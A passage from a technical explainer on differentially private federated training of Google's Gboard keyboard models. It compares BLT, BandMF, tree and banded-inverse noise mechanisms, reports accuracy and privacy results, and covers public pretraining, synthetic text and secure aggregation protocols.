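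$$1 + \frac{\omega x}{1-\theta x} = \frac{1-(\theta-\omega)x}{1-\theta x}, \qquad\text{with reciprocal}\qquad 1 - \frac{\omega x}{1-(\theta-\omega)x} .$$

The reciprocal has the same form, with scale $-\omega$ and decay $\theta - \omega$. With $d$ buffers, the series is a ratio of two polynomials of degree at most $d$. Taking the reciprocal swaps the numerator and denominator, and splitting the result into partial fractions gives $d$ new scales and decays.

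The split works as long as the new decays are real and distinct. McMahan and Pillutla (2025), in *An Inversion Theorem for Buffered Linear Toeplitz (BLT) Matrices*, prove that they are when the original decays are distinct and the scales are positive with a sum below 1. The new scales are then all negative. If $\sum_j \omega_j/\theta_j < 1$ as well, the new decays $\hat\theta_j$ lie between 0 and 1 and alternate with the old ones:

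$$\theta_1 > \hat\theta_1 > \theta_2 > \hat\theta_2 > \cdots > \theta_d > \hat\theta_d .$$

Every round then subtracts some of the noise from every earlier round.

The two-line update doesn't use $C^{-1}$, but the optimizer does, because MaxLoss and RmsLoss both depend on $B$, whose coefficients are the running totals of the coefficients of $C^{-1}$. McMahan and colleagues minimize either loss with standard gradient methods.

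The optimizer repeats this calculation many times. Computing 200,000 coefficients of the inverse took 4.8 seconds by solving the equations one after another, and 0.000045 seconds with the formula for the inverse BLT.

### Why about four buffers are enough

McMahan and colleagues published the four-buffer BLTs they used for Gboard. The one designed for a min separation of 400 rounds and five participations has these parameters, rounded:

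| Buffer | Decay $\theta_j$ | Scale $\omega_j$ | Rounds for noise to fade to about a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9999999999 | 0.007 | effectively never |
| 2 | 0.9944 | 0.106 | 180 |
| 3 | 0.8986 | 0.190 | 10 |
| 4 | 0.4912 | 0.197 | 1 to 2 |

The buffers cover very different time scales, so together they can follow a curve that falls quickly at first and then slowly. The resulting coefficients stay close to those of the square-root factorization over short distances:

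| Distance $i$ in rounds | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 100 | 400 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLT | 0.500 | 0.380 | 0.313 | 0.181 | 0.068 | 0.019 | 0.007 |
| Square root | 0.500 | 0.375 | 0.313 | 0.176 | 0.056 | 0.028 | 0.018 |

The BLT's coefficients are much smaller at 400 rounds and beyond. This helps when phones can return after 400 rounds, because smaller coefficients reduce the overlap between a user's old and new updates.

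Dvijotham and colleagues explain theoretically why few buffers suffice. The power series of the square-root factorization is $1/\sqrt{1-x}$, while that of a BLT is a ratio of polynomials, which can approximate a square root very accurately even at low degree. For users who take part once, they prove that a number of buffers proportional to $\log^2(n/\mu)$ brings MaxLoss within $\mu$ of that of the best possible lower-triangular Toeplitz matrix. In practice, five buffers with numerically optimized parameters bring MaxLoss within 1% of that optimum for ten million rounds. Even with one buffer, MaxLoss grows only as $n^{1/6}$, compared with $n^{1/2}$ for independent noise.

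In the settings that McMahan and colleagues tested, using more than four buffers did not reduce the noise further. Extra buffers can slightly worsen the results, because quite different parameters produce nearly the same coefficients, which makes the optimization harder.

### How the mechanisms compare

McMahan and colleagues rate four mechanisms for federated training. The ratings for noise and fragility are their judgement, based on numerical comparisons. Fragility is how much worse a mechanism performs when engineers misjudge the number of rounds or the min separation.

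| Mechanism | Vectors stored | Cost of one optimization step | Noise | Fragility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLT | about 4 | low, grows as $n$ | low | low |
| BandMF | $\hat b$ | high, grows as $n^2$ | lowest | medium |
| Banded Toeplitz | $\hat b$ | low, grows as $n$ | low | medium |
| Tree | $\lceil\log_2 n\rceil$ | none, the matrix is fixed | high | low |

They also calculated the noise for a simulated run of 2,052 rounds in which each user takes part six times, 342 rounds apart. MaxLoss is the larger loss in each row because the noisiest total has at least as much noise as the average.

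| Mechanism | Vectors stored | RmsLoss | MaxLoss |
|---|---|---|---|
| BandMF, band of 342 | 342 | 8.60 | 10.21 |
| BLT for six participations, 3 buffers | 3 | 9.33 | 10.79 |
| BLT for six participations, 2 buffers | 2 | 9.34 | 10.81 |
| BLT for one participation, 5 buffers | 5 | 10.87 | 11.40 |
| Tree with Honaker's full method | 2,052 | 12.47 | 14.98 |

By either measure, the three-buffer BLT has 6% to 8% more noise than BandMF but uses less than a hundredth of the memory. Designing the BLT for the actual number of participations matters more than adding buffers. The tree does worst, even with Honaker's full method and a sensitivity calculation that can only favour it.

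The experiment left out banded Toeplitz matrices. In a separate calculation for 2,000 rounds and five participations, the BLT had similar or less noise than two banded Toeplitz designs, depending on the minimum separation. McKenna compared BandMF with trees and BLTs and also found BandMF to be a leading method for federated training without amplification.

### Misjudging the number of rounds or the min separation

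These comparisons favour BandMF because its band exactly matches the min separation, which engineers who rely on timers can only estimate in advance.

If phones rejoin training sooner than the band allows, an algorithm by Choquette-Choo and colleagues still bounds the increased sensitivity. A narrower band makes such early rejoining less likely but cancels less noise.

McMahan and colleagues tested both errors with mechanisms designed for a minimum separation of 400 rounds. For two participations, the BLT had less noise than BandMF when the actual separation was below 390 or above 700 rounds, and BandMF had less noise in between.

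BandMF also did much worse than the BLT in the 2,000-round example with a min separation of 999, because all its columns have the same length. In a BLT, the end of the run cuts off late columns, so with the Gboard parameters above, the column for round 1,999 has a squared length of 1.25, compared with about 3.25 for the first.

BandMF defines coefficients only for the $n$ rounds it was designed for. If engineers are unsure how long training will last, they can design it for a longer run and stop early, which works well but requires more computation for the optimization. A BLT can continue for any number of rounds because its formula gives every further coefficient. Google designed the BLTs it used for Spain, Indonesia and Brazil to cover 4,000 rounds, although training usually ended before round 2,000. McMahan and colleagues suggest the BLT designed for a min separation of 400 as a reasonable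 default for other populations.

### Regenerating noise instead of storing it

DP-λCGD, introduced by Kalinin and colleagues in 2026, removes the need to store noise vectors. In each round, it subtracts a fraction $\lambda$ of the previous round's fresh noise, which it regenerates by returning the pseudorandom generator to a saved state. This state is small and determines all of the generator's later output.

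DP-λCGD regenerates the previous round's noise instead of storing it. This adds little computation because $C^{-1}$ is zero except on the diagonal and the one below it, so each round needs only the current and previous noise vectors. BandMF and BLT would have to regenerate the noise from round 1 onward, since their correlated noise still contains it. On the larger models tested, DP-λCGD took at most 2% longer than DP-SGD. Keeping one old noise vector in main memory instead made the slowest cases take over 70% longer.

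The method's noise level depends strongly on whether privacy amplification is available. Kalinin and colleagues calculated RmsLoss, scaled to the stated $\varepsilon$, for ten epochs of training on CIFAR-10. For DP-λCGD, the table uses the best of three values of $\lambda$.

| Method | Vectors stored | $\varepsilon = 8$, no amplification | $\varepsilon = 1$, with amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
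| DP-SGD | 0 | 83.9 | 40.1 |
| DP-λCGD | 0 | 12.7 | 31.7 |
| BandMF, band of 16 | 15 | 22.1 | 37.1 |
| BLT | 4 to 5 | 8.1 | 36.0 |
| BandMF, band of one epoch | one epoch's worth | 7.8 | 35.9 |

Without amplification, which is the usual case for phones, DP-λCGD adds over 50% more noise than a BLT. For a keyboard model, saving 0.1 GB on a server would not justify that extra noise. Kalinin and colleagues tested the method only on centralized image and text classification, with privacy for single examples. They also warn that common pseudorandom generators are not cryptographically secure, which could weaken the privacy guarantee. A secure generator would be slower, so regenerating noise might lose its advantage over storing it.

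### Banded inverses for many epochs

DP-λCGD is the example with the narrowest band of a design that makes $C^{-1}$ banded instead of $C$. *Back to Square Roots* (2025) takes the inverse of the square-root factorization, with coefficients $1, -\tfrac12, -\tfrac18, -\tfrac1{16}, \dots$, and sets all but the first few coefficients to zero. The server then needs only the most recent fresh noise vectors, which it can store or regenerate.

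The paper also shows that when each example appears $k$ times at regular intervals in a multi-epoch run, the best possible RmsLoss grows as $k + \sqrt k\,\log n$. The loss grows as $k + \sqrt k\,n^{1/4}$ for DP-λCGD and as $\sqrt{nk}$ for unamplified DP-SGD. In a CIFAR-10 experiment with amplification at $\varepsilon = 9$, the banded inverse reached 61.8% accuracy after ten epochs, compared with 49.8% for banding the square root itself and 44.6% for DP-SGD.

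*Beyond Square Roots* (2026) generalizes these designs to fraction-root factorizations. For 2,048 rounds and eight participations, these factorizations had the least noise under strict privacy with amplification, less than even a BandMF optimized for that setting. Without amplification, BandMF still had the lowest RmsLoss. The results therefore matter mainly for data centres, where the training program controls the sampling.

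### Cocoon: when the noise history outgrows the GPU

For large models, even a narrow band can require more memory than the available graphics processors (GPUs) have. McKenna spread the noise over many machines. In *Cocoon*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) measured the overhead of BandMF on a server with eight modest GPUs.

Training slowed down most for recommendation models, which look up entries in very large tables. Each step uses only a few entries, so training is fast, but every entry needs noise. With a band of 16, the two largest recommendation models took 6 to 14 times as long to train as with independent noise. A language model with 350 million weights slowed down little when the noise history fitted in main memory. GPT2-L, a larger language model, took about three to four times as long on two GPUs because 63% of its noise history had to be stored in slower add-on memory.

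Cocoon splits each noise vector across GPUs, main memory and add-on memory, and computes each part of the weighted sum near where it is stored. This made training large models 1.23 to 2.32 times as fast. These figures rely partly on emulation because the add-on memory, which has its own processor, was a prototype.

For recommendation models, Cocoon generates most of the noise before training. It adds up the noise for each rarely used table entry and applies it just before the entry's next use, which made training 2.33 to 10.82 times as fast.

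This shortcut assumes that an attacker sees only the finished model and that the schedule for using each entry is known in advance. Neither assumption holds in the usual form of federated training, where phones receive intermediate models and join at unpredictable times. Kim and colleagues evaluated the system only for centralized training. A BLT avoids much of the problem because four buffers use only as much memory as a band of five.

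## What privacy costs in accuracy

RmsLoss and MaxLoss measure how much noise reaches a model, but measuring how much that noise worsens its predictions requires training the model. Most of the published evidence comes from Google's tests on Gboard users and a public benchmark built from Stack Overflow posts. On the benchmark, the best private models lose about half a percentage point of accuracy at $\varepsilon \approx 8$ and about two points at $\varepsilon = 2$. Gboard's private models predict about as well as the non-private neural networks they replaced. The main drawback there is that small language communities get weaker privacy guarantees.

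### Stack Overflow in 2021

The benchmark groups posts by author, so each of its roughly 342,000 authors can stand in for a phone. The model is a small recurrent network similar to Gboard's, and its accuracy is the share of words in held-out posts that it predicts correctly.

Kairouz and colleagues trained the model for 1,600 rounds with 100 users per round. Without privacy, it reached 25.15% accuracy. They compared tree-based DP-FTRL with DP-FedAvg, which they call DP-SGD, and calculated $\varepsilon$ for DP-FedAvg with and without privacy amplification.

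At $\varepsilon \approx 18$, amplified DP-SGD reached about 19% accuracy and DP-FTRL about 21%. DP-FTRL was ahead only at larger $\varepsilon$. With 400 users per round, DP-FTRL beat the 100-user DP-SGD at every privacy level, but it used four times the computation. DP-SGD without amplification is the fairer comparison for phones, because phones cannot satisfy the sampling assumption that amplification requires. With 100 users, unamplified DP-SGD never matched the amplified version, and it fell further behind as privacy became stricter.

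All these models lost several points of accuracy because 100 users per round are too few. With that cohort, DP-FTRL could reach 24.5% with a noise multiplier of 0.149, whereas DP-SGD needed one of 0.007 to do the same. Even 0.149 gives almost no protection, since $\rho$ is then about 250. But raising the multiplier and the cohort size by the same factor leaves the noise in the average unchanged, so a multiplier of 7 should give about the same accuracy with 4,700 users per round.

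Xu and colleagues relied on these simulations when they chose a noise multiplier of 7 and 6,500 phones per round for Gboard. The Stack Overflow dataset is too small for a realistic test at that scale, because each user would have to take part about 30 times in 1,600 rounds.

DP-FTRL's advantage over amplified DP-SGD also depended on the accuracy target. To reach 24.5% accuracy, DP-FTRL needed fewer users per round at every $\varepsilon$ up to 50, but to reach 23% it needed fewer only when $\varepsilon$ was above 8.8.

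### Larger cohorts and better noise

Choquette-Choo, McMahan and colleagues closed most of the gap a year later in *Multi-Epoch Matrix Factorization Mechanisms for Private Machine Learning* (2022). They trained for about 2,050 rounds with 1,000 users in each, so every user took part six times, and they optimized the noise matrix for that participation pattern. The table includes their comparison runs.

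| Method | Users per round | $\varepsilon$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy, retuned | 1,000 | none | 25.43% |
| DP-SGD with amplification | 1,000 | 8.8 | 23.4% |
| Matrix for one participation, one pass | 167 | 8.8 | 24.11% |
| Matrix for six participations | 1,000 | 8.8 | 24.94% |
| Matrix for six participations | 1,000 | 17.7 | 25.25% |
| Tree | 1,000 | 21.0 | 24.86% |

The tree reached only about 21% at a similar $\varepsilon$ in 2021, so much of the improvement came from the larger cohort and better tuning. The new matrix gave slightly better accuracy than the tree at less than half the $\varepsilon$. DP-SGD came last at $\varepsilon = 8.8$, even though the method of calculating $\varepsilon$ was favourable to it. The researchers calculated $\varepsilon$ for Poisson sampling, but their program shuffled the users. They acknowledge that this is incorrect and did it to match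 earlier work.

They also estimated the accuracy that private training could reach with unlimited computation. If all users took part in every round, which would take 342 times as much computation, accuracy would be about 25.31% at $\varepsilon = 17.7$. The six-participation run was within 0.06 percentage points of that.

Noisy training can also fail to converge, as it did in three of four reported runs at $\varepsilon \approx 9$ with a high learning rate. When the server discarded extremely large updates instead of clipping them, all three repeat runs converged.

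Choquette-Choo and colleagues added BandMF to the comparison in 2023. When phones had to wait 342 rounds between participations, BandMF and the 2022 matrix both beat earlier methods. In a simulated data centre, where amplification is possible, BandMF was clearly the most accurate method for $\varepsilon$ between 1 and 8. The best bands there were narrow, from 9 rounds at $\varepsilon = 1$ to 64 at $\varepsilon = 8$.

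In 2024 McMahan and colleagues repeated the phone experiment with BLTs:

| Mechanism | Accuracy at $\varepsilon = 2$ | Accuracy at $\varepsilon = 8$ |
|---|---|---|
| BandMF, band of 342 | 23.21% | 24.86% |
| BLT for six participations, 3 buffers | 23.13% | 24.87% |
| BLT for one participation, 5 buffers | 22.40% | 24.63% |
| Tree with Honaker's full method | 22.54% | 24.47% |

Repeated runs on this benchmark typically differ by 0.2 points or more, so BandMF and the best BLT are indistinguishable. Their lead over the tree is large enough to be real, particularly at $\varepsilon = 2$. The one-participation BLT has less noise than the tree by both RmsLoss and MaxLoss, yet it did no better at $\varepsilon = 2$.

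More recent work on noise design has often measured accuracy on images. In the CIFAR-10 experiment from *Back to Square Roots*, the banded inverse reached 47.5% accuracy after three epochs, higher than DP-SGD's accuracy after ten. *Beyond Square Roots* improved on that design in 2026, on CIFAR-10 and the harder CIFAR-100. These results suggest that better noise design still improves accuracy, but the main comparisons use amplification, which training on phones cannot use.

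### What Gboard's users noticed

Google tests a new keyboard model by giving it to some users while others keep the old one. The Spanish model of 2022, with $\varepsilon = 8.9$, was the first with a formal privacy guarantee to be tested this way. By 2023, Xu and colleagues had trained and deployed more than twenty private models, with $\rho$ between 0.2 and 2. The table shows their next-word models, except for two runs with secure aggregation. "Accuracy" is the change in how often a suggestion matched the word the user finally typed, and "picked" is the change in how often users tapped a suggestion.

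| Model | Replaced | Population (millions) | Rounds | Min separation | $\rho$ | Accuracy (%) | Picked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, Germany | word counts | 3.24 | 930 | 212 | 0.48 | +12.49 | +8.28 |
| English, UK | word counts | 2.38 | 980 | 226 | 0.48 | +7.72 | +3.26 |
| French, France | word counts | 2.79 | 1,280 | 180 | 0.89 | +8.50 | +3.78 |
| Italian, Italy | word counts | 3.32 | 1,620 | 303 | 0.71 | +9.86 | +3.98 |
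| Portuguese, Portugal | word counts | 0.83 | 530 | 54 | 1.86 | +7.82 | +3.99 |
| Spanish, Spain | private network | 4.21 | 1,900 | 526 | 0.35 | +0.48 | +0.29 |
| English, US | non-private network | 13 | 2,800 | 371 | 1.31 | +0.11 | −0.39 |
| Portuguese, Brazil | non-private network | 16.6 | 3,600 | 909 | 0.45 | +0.29 | +0.18 |
| English, India | non-private network | 7.72 | 1,290 | 170 | 1.14 | +0.40 | +0.19 |
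| Spanish, Mexico | non-private network | 9.96 | 1,980 | 343 | 0.64 | +0.29 | −0.15 |
| Spanish, Argentina | mixed | 4.09 | 640 | 90 | 0.84 | +3.50 | +0.25 |

The large gains in the first five rows come from replacing word counts with a neural network, so they provide little evidence of how much privacy reduces accuracy. The four models that replaced non-private networks are better evidence. Their accuracy rose slightly, and users picked their suggestions about as often as before.

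These four tests support the conclusion that Google could switch to private training without making its keyboard noticeably worse, but even they do not isolate the effect of privacy. The private models were first pretrained on public text, while the older networks were the ones in use at the time. A non-private network with the same pretraining might have beaten both.

Across seven of the models that re-rank candidate words, the share of words that users changed fell by 0.7% to 2.0%, and typing speed rose by 0.3% to 0.8%.

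Google sometimes trains a model for longer than next-word prediction requires. By round 1,240, the Spanish model predicted words about as well as its predecessor. Google continued to round 1,900 because Smart Compose, which suggests longer phrases, uses the same model and kept improving. At round 1,240, Smart Compose offered suggestions 4.23% more often than it did with the older model, and by round 1,900 it offered them 9.51% more often.

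### Better noise in production

Choquette-Choo and colleagues tested BandMF on a Spanish Gboard model in 2023. They tuned it to leave about as much noise in the running totals as the tree did, so the gain would appear as stronger privacy. Both runs used 6,500 phones in each of 2,000 rounds. BandMF lowered $\rho$ from 0.52 to 0.24 and $\varepsilon$ from 6.69 to 4.35, with slightly higher accuracy.

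The two runs had slightly different settings. Phones could return after 385 rounds in the BandMF run and after 390 in the tree run. Only the BandMF run lowered its learning rate towards the end, which may explain its higher accuracy. The learning rate does not affect the privacy calculation, so the drop in $\rho$ still comes from the noise design.

*Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) reports that Google had launched more than thirty private Gboard models, with $\varepsilon$ between 0.994 and 13.69. A model for Brazil and a Spanish model for Latin America had the lowest value. Training in Brazil ran for 2,000 rounds over 14 days, with more than 12,000 phones in each round and no phone taking part more than twice.

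McMahan and colleagues then compared BLTs with the mechanisms Google was already using for four language tasks. The ranges in the table show how much accuracy varied across rounds near the reported one.

| Task | Mechanism | Phones per round | Accuracy (%) | $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, Spain | BandMF | 6,500 | 14.07 ± 0.06 | 4.82 |
| | BLT | 6,500 | 13.98 ± 0.11 | 3.46 |
| Indonesian, Indonesia | Tree | 6,500 | 5.80 ± 0.10 | 9.29 |
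| | BLT | 6,500 | 5.87 ± 0.04 | 3.93 |
| Portuguese, Brazil | BandMF | 6,500 | 13.77 ± 0.36 | 1.32 |
| | BLT | 6,500 | 13.86 ± 0.25 | 1.25 |
| | BLT | 12,000 | 13.96 ± 0.18 | 0.98 |
| Portuguese, Portugal | Tree | 3,000 | 13.58 ± 0.06 | 11.27 |
| | BLT | 3,000 | 13.76 ± 0.11 | 10.19 |
| | BLT | 6,000 | 13.66 ± 0.04 | 8.19 |

Accuracy hardly changed, so the benefit was again stronger privacy. The privacy gain was largest in Indonesia, where the BLT replaced tree aggregation. In Spain, BandMF was at a disadvantage because phones returned after about 300 rounds, while its band spanned 400. In live tests, the share of corrected words and typing speed each changed by less than 0.4%.

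By May 2025 Google had replaced its remaining non-private federated models in Gboard. The company's 2026 results come from a newer system that processes encrypted uploads on trusted hardware.

### Pretraining on public text

Part of Gboard's success comes from text that the privacy guarantee does not cover. Before private training starts, Xu and colleagues train each model on the multilingual version of C4, a large collection of public web pages. The model learns common words and grammar from these pages, so training on phones only has to adapt it to how people type.

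For UK English, pretraining saved about 1,000 rounds at the same noise multiplier. With fewer rounds, each phone takes part fewer times. If the 2022 Spanish model had needed 1,000 rounds instead of 2,000, no phone could have taken part more than four times, and $\rho$ would have been at most 0.41 instead of 0.81.

Even with pretraining, accuracy can fall in the first few rounds of private training. Beyond a certain point, pretraining on more web text doesn't improve the final model, so Google uses half of C4. Pretrained models were also hard to fine-tune when they used the same table of word vectors for input and output, a common way to save space. Google therefore gave its models separate tables, which makes the models larger.

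Florian Tramèr, Gautam Kamath and Nicholas Carlini criticised this approach in *Considerations for Differentially Private Learning with Large-Scale Public Pretraining* (2022). They argue that text on the open web can still be sensitive. People post things by mistake, or post about others without asking, and a model can memorise what they wrote. If companies call such a model "private", the public may stop trusting differential privacy.

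This criticism applies to Gboard. If a page in C4 contains Anna's phone number, DP-FTRL does nothing to hide it, because the noise protects only what people type on their phones. Anyone could already find the number on the web, but if Anna gets the page taken down, the model will still have learned from it. An accurate description of the guarantee has to say which data it covers.

Their second objection is that standard test data often resemble the public data used for pretraining, so good results may not carry over to medical records or other text that is rare on the web. This objection applies less to Gboard, because Google measures its models on what users actually type. McMahan and colleagues also cite evidence that training on user data remains necessary for good accuracy, even with web-scale text and language models with billions of parameters.

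They also point out that pretraining helps the largest models most, and that people cannot run those models on their own devices, so users would have to send their private data to a company to benefit from them. Gboard's models avoid this problem because they are small enough to run on the phone.

### Small populations

A small population limits both the cohort size and the min separation. Google estimates that the Portuguese model for Brazil has 20 times as many devices available as the one for Portugal. In the BLT experiments, Brazil's best run had $\rho = 0.014$ and Portugal's had $\rho = 0.75$, about 54 times as much, although Portugal's model trained for only 320 rounds, compared with 2,000 for Brazil's.

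Doubling the cohort in Portugal from 3,000 to 6,000 phones helped, but the minimum separation fell from 92 rounds to 49. To match Brazil's $\rho$ with the same phones and rounds, the server would have to add about 7.3 times as much noise to every update, which would make the model worse. For Portugal, Google mostly accepted weaker privacy instead. The re-ranking model it launched there has $\varepsilon = 8.19$, while Brazil's has $\varepsilon = 1.23$.

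A large population makes strong privacy possible, but engineers still have to choose settings that achieve it. The US English model in the 2023 table has a much higher $\rho$ than the Spanish one, despite having three times as many devices. It trained for longer, and its phones could participate again after 48 hours instead of 144. In the later launches, the re-ranking model for Mexico has $\varepsilon = 11.58$ and the one for Spain has 4.

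Developers can pool users from countries that share a language, but this option isn't available for a language with few speakers worldwide. The Latin American model that reached $\varepsilon = 0.994$ used pooling, and according to Xu and Zhang it also improved the keyboard significantly in many countries. Google launched it in Colombia, Ecuador, Guatemala, Mexico and Venezuela.

### Larger models

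All these Gboard models have fewer than ten million parameters because they have to respond quickly on an ordinary phone. It is uncertain how well the results carry over to the much larger language models now in wide use.

Pretrained models perform much better under noise than the size of the noise relative to the updates would suggest. Even in Gboard's smallest models, one draw of noise is longer than the average clipped update can be. With the same settings and a billion weights, the noise would have length 170, while the average update still could not exceed 5. Yet Xuechen Li and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* (2021) that private fine-tuning does not tend to get worse as pretrained models grow, although they protected single examples rather than users.

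In the 2024 paper *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy*, Zachary Charles and colleagues compared two ways to train in a data centre. One samples individual examples, clips each gradient, and adds enough noise to protect everything a user contributed. The other samples users and clips each user's combined gradient, much as DP-FedAvg does. Sampling users generally worked better when each person's examples were varied, and its advantage was significant under strict privacy or with a large computing budget. The experiments included models with hundreds of millions of parameters and datasets with hundreds of thousands of users.

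Lynn Chua and colleagues made a similar comparison in *Mind the Privacy Unit!*. They pointed out that protecting single examples leaves someone who contributes many texts more exposed than someone who contributes one. They also studied how to choose which of a user's texts to train on.

Both studies used forms of DP-SGD and assumed that the server can sample at random, so they are not evidence about DP-FTRL on phones. Fine-tuning with user-level privacy at a larger scale can still reduce accuracy substantially. In the DP-LAC experiment, privacy lowered a billion-parameter model's accuracy by about 14 percentage points, although the experiment had only 1,000 simulated users.

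Google has also trained a billion-parameter language model, VaultGemma (2025), from scratch with differential privacy. Its guarantee of $\varepsilon \le 2$ applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), so a person whose writing fills many sequences gets weaker protection. Google judged the model comparable to non-private ones from about five years earlier.

BLTs would keep the memory for correlated noise manageable at this size, but phones would still have to download and train the model.

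### Synthetic text as an alternative

A company can use a large model to write artificial text and train a small model on it, instead of training a large model on private text. The simplest version needs no private data. In *Prompt Public Large Language Models to Synthesize Data for Private On-Device Applications* (2024), Shanshan Wu and colleagues at Google asked a public language model to rewrite web text and invent new text in the style of phone messages. Pretraining on this text gave relative improvements of 19.0% and 22.8% in next-word accuracy on real Gboard data, compared with pretraining on ordinary web text. After private training on phones, accuracy was better than or similar to that of the usual approach, so much of the initial gain disappeared.

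Other methods let private data guide what the large model writes. In *PrE-Text* (2024), by Charlie Hou and colleagues, phones compare candidate texts with their own data and vote for the closest ones. The server adds noise to the vote counts, and a language model produces variations on the winners for the next vote. The noise is added to one count per candidate instead of one number per model weight, so it doesn't grow with the size of the model trained on the text. By the post-processing property of differential privacy, that model has the same privacy guarantee as the noisy votes.

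In their experiments, small models trained on this text beat small models trained on the devices, at both $\varepsilon = 1.29$ and $\varepsilon = 7.58$. The method took a ninth of the rounds and about a hundredth of the communication per round. However, votes can only select from what the public model can write, so new slang or a poorly documented language may never appear among the candidates. The method also relies on a model trained on web text, so Tramèr and colleagues' objection about sensitive public data applies to it.

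## Who must be trusted: secure aggregation and trusted hardware

In the Gboard deployments of 2022 to 2024, Google's server added the noise. The privacy guarantee therefore depended on the server adding the noise as described and discarding the updates it had received. Xu and colleagues assume an "honest-but-curious" server, whose operator follows the protocol but may look at any data that pass through the server.

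In each round, their software adds the change in the noise, $b_t - b_{t-1}$, to the new sum and updates the model, so an honest server never stores a running total without noise. But it does have to store the noise, and anyone who obtained that could subtract it from the published models. According to Daly and colleagues, device owners could inspect the software on their phones with substantial effort, but they could not inspect the programs on Google's servers.

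### Adding up updates without seeing them

Secure aggregation gives the server the sum of a round's updates while hiding each individual update. In a simple version, every pair of phones agrees on a random number, which one phone adds to its message and the other subtracts.

Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla hold the numbers 7, 5 and 2, and all arithmetic is modulo 100. Anna and Ben agree on 61, Anna and Carla on 30, and Ben and Carla on 88. Anna sends 7 + 61 + 30 = 98. Ben sends 5 − 61 + 88 = 32. Carla sends 2 − 30 − 88 = −116, which is 84 modulo 100. The server adds 98, 32 and 84 to get 214, or 14 modulo 100, which is the correct sum. Each message on its own is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99.

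This works only for whole numbers in a fixed range, and model updates are vectors of fractions. Xu and colleagues convert them in five steps:

1. The phone clips its update to length $\zeta$ and multiplies it by a large scale $s$.
2. It applies a random rotation, the same for every phone in the round, which spreads the update's length evenly over the $d$ weights.
3. It caps every entry at $\pm L$, where $L = \lceil 2s\zeta \ln d/\sqrt d\,\rceil$. After the rotation, entries almost never reach this limit.
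4. It rounds each entry randomly to a neighbouring whole number, so that 2.3 becomes 2 with probability 70% and 3 with probability 30%.
5. It adds $L$ to every entry to make it non-negative, and sends the result through secure aggregation modulo $M = 2Lm + 1$.

The modulus $M$ is large enough that the sum over $m$ phones never wraps around. The server reverses the shift, rotation and scaling, then adds the DP-FTRL noise as usual.

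Random rounding can make an update longer than $\zeta$. An entry halfway between two whole numbers moves by $\tfrac12$ in either direction, which adds $\tfrac14$ to the expected squared length, so $d$ entries can add $d/4$. The phone repeats the rounding until the squared length is within a fixed bound. In Google's settings, and after undoing the scaling, this bound is

$$\zeta_{\text{round}}^2 = \zeta^2 + \frac{d}{4s^2} + \frac{\zeta}{s} + \frac{\sqrt d}{2s^2}.$$

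The privacy calculation must use $\zeta_{\text{round}}$ for the sensitivity, so if the noise is unchanged, $\rho$ grows by a factor of $\zeta_{\text{round}}^2/\zeta^2$. The table applies the formulas to the smallest Gboard models, which have 2.4 million weights, using a clipping norm of 5 and 6,500 phones per round.

| Scale $s$ | Increase in $\rho$ | Bits sent per weight |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 240% | 17 |
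| 1,000 | 2.4% | 21 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 24 |

A few extra bits per weight make the privacy loss from rounding negligible. Google's production version skipped the cap in step 3, so a sum could wrap around, but Xu and colleagues put the probability of this at less than $2 \times 10^{-27}$.

Google trained two next-word models this way. The Spanish model reached $\rho = 0.52$ after 1,750 rounds, compared with 0.35 for the run without secure aggregation. The slower training reduced the min separation, so some phones took part four times instead of three. The US English model reached $\rho = 0.25$ after 1,360 rounds, compared with 1.31 without secure aggregation, but that difference comes from a shorter run and a timer three times as long. In live tests, both models were about as accurate as their counterparts.

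### What the server still learns

Secure aggregation hides Anna's individual update, but the server still receives the exact sum of the updates before adding noise. If Anna is the only person in the round who typed a certain rare word, the part of the sum that changes that word's input vector comes only from her phone.

A dishonest operator could fill the round with phones it controls, which is called a Sybil attack. It would know what those phones sent, so it could subtract their updates from the sum to get Anna's.

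With independent noise, phones can hide the exact sum from the server by adding the noise themselves. If each of 6,500 phones adds noise with variance $\sigma^2\zeta^2/6500$, the sum contains noise with the full variance $\sigma^2\zeta^2$. One phone's noise is too small to protect its owner, but secure aggregation shows the server only the total.

*Secure Stateful Aggregation* (Ball, Bell-Clark and colleagues, 2024) explains why this does not work directly for correlated noise. In the four-round square-root example, round 2 has to add $z_2 - \tfrac12 z_1$. Each phone in round 1 generated a small part of $z_1$. By round 2 many of those phones are offline, and timers may keep them out of training for hundreds of rounds. They cannot leave $z_1$ with the server, because the server could subtract it from the result of round 1. The noise therefore has to stay secret and available for the whole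 run, even though no phone is available for that long.

### Passing the noise from phone to phone

*DMM* (Bienstock, Kumar and Polychroniadou, 2024) solves this problem with secret sharing. To share a number, a phone picks a random polynomial whose value at zero is that number, and gives every other phone one point on the curve. If the polynomial has degree $t$, any $t+1$ points determine it, while $t$ points reveal nothing about the secret. Phones can also add their shares of two secrets to get shares of the sum.

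The phones in each round hold shares of the earlier noise that later rounds will need. They combine these with shares of their new updates and new noise, so the server can reconstruct only the sum of the updates with correlated noise added. Before leaving, they divide their shares among the phones of the next round.

In simulations with 40 users per round, Bienstock and colleagues found that removing the trusted server reduced accuracy only slightly. On Stack Overflow next-word prediction, their method was five to six percentage points more accurate than the best earlier method in which phones add the noise, and nearly as accurate as central BandMF. They attribute the remaining gap mainly to rounding and modular arithmetic. On a second benchmark, handwritten characters, the gain over the earlier method was about four points.

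The main drawback is communication. With 64 users per round, each phone's traffic was 25.1 MB per round with tree noise, versus 16.2 MB with ordinary secure aggregation. With an optimized matrix it reached 4.68 GB, because phones have to pass on the noise from all previous rounds. That is far too much for a phone, so tree noise is the practical choice here, even though better mechanisms have replaced it on servers.

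Ball and colleagues store the noise on the server in encrypted form instead. The phones hold pieces of the decryption key and pass them on from round to round. The server combines the encrypted values as needed, and the phones jointly decrypt only the result. The scheme needs a banded matrix $C$, since a BLT does not combine easily with rounding to whole numbers. The server must also choose each round's phones two rounds in advance, which is difficult when phones come and go.

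Both protocols assume that most phones in a round are honest. In the configuration that Bienstock and colleagues measured, fewer than a third of the phones may cheat or drop out. A dishonest server that chooses the participants can violate this assumption by choosing phones it controls.

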